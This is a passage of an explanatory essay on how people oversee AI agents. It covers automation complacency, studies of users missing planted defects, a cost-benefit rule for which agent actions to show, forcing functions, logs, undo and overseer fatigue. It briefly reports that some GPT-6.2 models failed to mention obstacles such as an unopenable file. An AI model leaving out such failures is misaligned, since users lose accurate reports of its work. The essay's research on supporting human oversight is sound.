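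Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is worrying because a growing number of people use agents to do work they couldn't do themselves, and they are the least able to check it.

Visible failures briefly made people more careful. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If one success is enough to restore trust, an occasional obvious mistake won't keep people alert for long. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

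People also did better in the second round, fixing 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. Between rounds, they had seen the results of their first three tasks, and one participant said this made them suspect "a trap". They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could explain part of the improvement, and people don't usually get this kind of feedback in ordinary work.

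The experiment is weaker evidence of complacency than its results might suggest. The agent gave participants correct code in only a third of the tasks, so they never had the long run of success that makes people stop checking. They still missed most of the silent defects, which is evidence that checking finished work is hard even with a tool that often fails. No comparison group checked a colleague's code or their own, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty is specific to AI. The researchers planted the defects, and how often people fixed them ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the 39% figure reflects these six tasks more than programmers in general.

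Some participants said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. That's plausible, but people would also say this after finding out they had missed something.

### From the cockpit to the office

People monitor badly when other work competes for their attention, and this is probably the cockpit result that carries over best to AI agents. It doesn't depend on anything specific to flying, and people who delegate work to an agent will almost always have other work to attend to. The effect of consistent reliability should carry over too, and the users who approve almost everything a coding agent asks for are behaving as the flight-simulator results would predict.

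The figures from these experiments don't apply to office agents. Singh and colleagues' routine missed at least one malfunction in eight, which would be a terrible rate for an agent that files email. Their participants used it for two hours with nothing at stake, while an office worker may use the same email agent for a year and lose a client over a mistake. That risk should make her more careful, but a year without visible trouble should have the opposite effect. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

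Faults in written work are also harder to see. Anyone who looks at a failed gauge can see that it is out of range, but meeting notes that leave out a client's condition look normal. The cockpit research probably underestimates how hard it is to catch errors in written work, because it mostly examines whether people look. In the coding study, many people looked and still missed the problem.

Office workers have one advantage over pilots, who must notice a failure within seconds while flying the aircraft. The account manager can usually check her agent's work an hour later, or on Friday afternoon with her email and documents closed, so that checking is her only task. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study were very good at catching failures under that condition.

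## What to keep visible, and how

If an agent takes 500 actions a day, the account manager can't review a week of its work in one Friday afternoon. She can look at only a few actions, so the software has to show her the right ones.

### A rule for what to show

A designer can compare what a look is worth with what it takes. Let p be the probability that the agent got something wrong, d the probability that the user catches the error when she looks, L the loss she then avoids, and c the cost of looking. On average, a look prevents a loss of p × d × L, so the software should show an item when

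p × d × L > c

This resembles Horvitz's rule for interruptions, except that the user pays c whether or not there is an error.

In an invented example, an email agent gets one action in a hundred wrong (p = 0.01). The account manager who uses it catches half of the errors she looks at (d = 0.5), and each look takes 20 seconds, including the time to get back to her work. If a misfiled message wastes one minute of her time, looking saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.3 seconds, so the agent should file messages silently and give her an undo button. A message to the wrong person might take two hours of apologies and repairs. Looking at that one saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 7,200 = 36 seconds, so the software should show it first. With these values, a look is worthwhile only if the error would waste more than 20 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

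People become less likely to catch an error as the software shows them more items, so every item a designer adds "just in case" makes the others less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear down people's scrutiny until they review by reflex. Suppose the account manager's chance of catching an error is 0.5 when she sees five outgoing messages a day and 0.2 when she sees 40. Each look takes 20 seconds, and saves 36 seconds on average with the shorter list but only 14.4 with the longer one. She would gain 80 seconds a day by checking five messages and lose 224 by checking 40, even if all 40 were as important as the first five.

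The rule also needs estimates, and the agent often supplies them. If it mistakes a lawyer's change to a clause for a routine notice, it will estimate L as close to zero and hide the message the user most needs to see. She can guard against this by naming categories that the software must always show, such as messages from lawyers or any that mention a price. Checking a random sample helps catch mistakes she didn't foresee. If the agent wrongly archives 2% of messages, and she checks ten archived messages at random every Friday, her chance of finding at least one mistake within five weeks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. At five seconds each, the 50 checks take about four minutes. They also give her a rough estimate of p, which she can't get from the few errors she happens to notice.

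When the agent knows that something went wrong, p is 1. A line such as "April's contracts are missing because the file wouldn't open" takes perhaps three seconds to read, so it is worth showing for almost any loss. It therefore matters that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models sometimes failed to mention such obstacles.

### Marking the doubtful passages

If software could shade the words most likely to be wrong, people could check those and skim the rest. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers AI-written code that contained errors and compared two kinds of shading with no shading.

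The first kind of shading marked the words to which the language model had given the lowest probability, and it didn't help on any measure. A model that has to name a function can choose from many good names, so each one is improbable. In one example, the shading fell on the function's name, while the mistake was a "1" that should have been "-1". The second kind marked the words that programmers were most likely to change. People finished sooner with it and made better-targeted edits. But the researchers predicted those changes by recording how nine other people had corrected the same code. An agent drafting a new email has no such record, though a vendor could learn something from the edits people make to millions of drafts.

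Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that marking uncertainty in AI answers can make people check them less. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on the doubtful words.

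People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no marks (73% against 67%). People who saw a score for each step clicked on the source links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the unmarked group, and they also searched the web less. One of them saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, and all three groups that saw uncertainty did slightly worse than the people who saw none. The AI was an older, small model whose estimates may have been overconfident, so better estimates might give better results. Still, a display that keeps people from opening the source probably lowers d.

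Marking the evidence has a similar drawback. In a test with 63 students, *HoT* (2025) highlighted the facts that an AI's answer relied on. The students checked answers faster but were also more inclined to believe them.

Shading can't reveal an omission, because there is no word to shade. If meeting notes record that the client agreed but omit the client's condition, "agreed" may well be the word with the highest model confidence.

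### Deciding before seeing the answer

Some designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, make people think before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. One forcing design made people choose before they saw the suggestion, another hid it behind a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

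When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the ordinary designs. They followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time instead of 64%. But people with no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the two kinds of design performed about equally, at 57% and 56%.

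Users rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a vendor who chose designs by customer satisfaction would tend to drop the designs that help most in those cases. The benefit was also less consistent for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it most.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to office work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They showed 214 people an AI's plan and draft for a writing task, and some had to answer questions about the plan first. For one kind of question, people identified the assumptions behind each step, and for another, they considered what would happen if a step changed. People who considered assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes, but did not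 differ significantly from people who answered no questions. Users again preferred the less effective kind of question.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people, the researchers report that the assumption questions made feedback less accurate. This analysis also reverses the paper's earlier finding about which tasks were hard, so the researchers may have mixed up their labels. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak support for asking questions about plans.

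I expect the idea to help most against omissions, though neither study tested this. The account manager could take about 15 seconds to type "renewing if price stays the same, contract by Friday" before she opens the notes of her call, then compare the notes with what she typed. She wouldn't do this for every meeting, but she might for a renewal.

### Planted failures

If reliable tools make people careless, a designer could deliberately let them see the tool fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

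In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice. The first group had apparently learned from the earlier miss.

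The lesson didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely for missed faults. An office worker who has caught her agent writing a clumsy reply may therefore be no more likely to check what it archived.

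The analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap at the first missed fault is large. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that instructions don't prevent automation bias, and the poor results of the students who had only heard a warning fit that conclusion.

Planted errors take time to find and make the tool look worse. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI to make diagrams, with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, users may give up a tool that would have helped them. An email agent could put one invented message in the archive each month and reveal it as soon as the user has checked the list. It should never plant an error in anything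 a client might see.

### Activity logs

A log takes no attention until someone opens it, and it can show what the agent did with each message. It works well for answering a question, such as where the supplier's reminder went, but is much less effective at prompting someone to ask one.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps and felt overwhelmed. The researchers then built an interface that made the steps easier to navigate, and it raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

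Another layout did a little better in *From Review to Reuse* (2026). In one task, an agent had to add new reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out ones that were already there. Nobody who checked the work in a chat window found the mistake, while two of the six people who saw the work laid out as a workflow did. Six people are too few to show that the layout caused the difference.

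*HANSEL* (2026) notes that most detailed records of agents' work are meant for the developers who build the agents. When the record is separate from the web pages the agent used, users have to find the relevant passage and work out how it connects to what the agent did. Each line in an email agent's log should therefore open the original message and the agent's reply side by side.

People also read logs selectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. A log can support spot checks by letting the user sort entries by sender or view ten at random.

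### Undo and delayed sending

Undo reduces the loss from an error and takes no attention until someone needs it. How much it helps depends on the action. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Clearing a draft is reversible. A mistaken announcement is compensatable because a correction can follow, but people will have read the first version. Completing a payment may be irreversible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that rolling back an agent's actions may be impossible when they are consequential and irreversible.

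Some actions can also be undone even though their consequences can't. The account manager can move the archived reminder back to her inbox with one click, but if she does so in March, the supplier may already have cut off the service. The one-minute loss in the earlier example applies only to messages that can wait until she finds them.

With delayed sending, the software holds the agent's reply for ten minutes or until the next morning, so a person can still cancel it. The delay takes none of the user's attention, but it helps only if somebody checks the message before it goes out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person isn't really in control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the change has happened. If the agent answers a client at nine in the evening, a ten-minute delay will be over before the account manager looks at her phone. Holding the reply until nine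 in the morning would work better, though an anxious client might mind the wait.

During the delay, a short display may be enough. Suppose she sees only the recipient and subject of each held message, which takes her five seconds to read instead of 20 but lowers her chance of spotting a wrong recipient from 0.5 to 0.3. Each look then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.3 × 7,200 = 21.6 seconds, a net gain of 16.6 seconds, compared with 16 for the full message. Showing only these fields means she wouldn't notice a wrong price, though.

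### Showing results instead of steps

Yang and colleagues built TaskVM to show people the state of their work instead of the agent's steps. In their example, a project briefing moves back a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking has to stay the same. For each item, TaskVM shows what the user wants, what must not change and what the applications currently display. A separate verifier checks new screenshots before the software marks the task as complete, so the agent can't just declare that it has finished.

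TaskVM met every requirement on 21 of 36 automated tasks, compared with 18 for the same AI model working directly, but it took about 2.2 times as long. That trade-off is reasonable for work that runs overnight, but less so when someone is waiting. The verifier used the same model as the agent, so both could misread a screen in the same way.

The researchers then compared TaskVM with a chat interface in a study of 37 people. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded work, including its errors. People felt more in control with TaskVM and trusted it more (5.5 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale). They also answered more questions about the state of the work correctly, 85% against 73%. Only eight people answered them with both interfaces, though, so the difference could be due to chance. When people had to step in and fix something, the same number succeeded with each interface.

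More trust without a clear gain in accuracy is a warning sign, especially since the interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people surer of wrong judgements. But TaskVM also gave people a way to undo errors, and eleven of the 37 used its rollback function, compared with two in the chat. A short list of results is easier to check than a long list of steps, and the list would be more convincing if an ordinary program, rather than another copy of the model, confirmed each result where possible.

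### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

All these remedies assume that the user stays able to judge what she sees. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that she may lose this ability, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

One concern about asking users to supervise AI agents is that they have to pursue their own goals while also approving actions, following the agent's plan and anticipating harm. The material arrives faster than they can read it, so they tire and start to approve by habit. Over time, they also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the better the machine gets, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

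They add that developers may use people's approvals to train the next model. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Research on automation and the behaviour of Codex users who stopped reading prompts both support the short-term part well. The evidence for the long-term part is thinner, and includes users' own accounts and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were handing over a task, not overseeing an agent for months, so the study can't show that oversight erodes judgement. The training loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

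Mitchell and colleagues group remedies into six kinds: friction at important moments, better choices about which actions need approval, monitoring of the overseer, training, breaks and rotation, and the design of the job. They ran no experiment, but other researchers have tested a few of these remedies or similar ones. Buçinca and colleagues tested having people decide first and letting them choose when to see the AI's answer, Bahner and colleagues tested planted errors, and OpenAI tested automatic checks with Auto-review.

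The paper makes two proposals of its own, both untested. One would track whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other would track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to score well. For example, a reviewer who knows her employer counts her requests for information can make requests without reading the replies.

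They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They seem right that adapting is difficult, but people may do it by learning which jobs to hand over and which to keep, not only by reading faster.

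Employers control most of the remedies, but the account manager can use a few on her own. Each week she can answer some clients without the agent, which keeps her in practice and gives her a standard for judging its drafts. She can also review its work before lunch instead of at the end of the day.

### Letting software do the check

For many actions, the best remedy may be to stop asking her. Suppose an ordinary program compares each recipient with the people already in the conversation and catches nine wrong recipients in ten. The chance of an undetected error falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so a look saves an average of only 3.6 seconds, which no longer justifies the 20 seconds it takes. She can use that time to check the messages that commit her to a price, since no program can check them against what she intended. Software can also act without asking her when it can reverse the action completely,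 because L is then small.

Mitchell and colleagues would accept some of this, since they propose automatic checks themselves. They reject the stronger view that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary, partly because users have conflicting needs that no agent can satisfy perfectly. For one person's email, automatic checks reach their practical limits sooner. A program can confirm that an attachment exists, but not that sending it was wise. Software can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a quote that a competitor has read. When the harm falls on someone outside the system, such as the supplier waiting for payment, it's possible that nobody will press undo.

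People can also become too confident when something passes a check, as they did with the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The researchers conclude that people need help recognising when the evidence they have can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. A line beside an email that reads "recipient and attachment checked, price not checked" takes a second longer to read than a green tick, but unlike the tick, it shows the sender what still needs their judgement.
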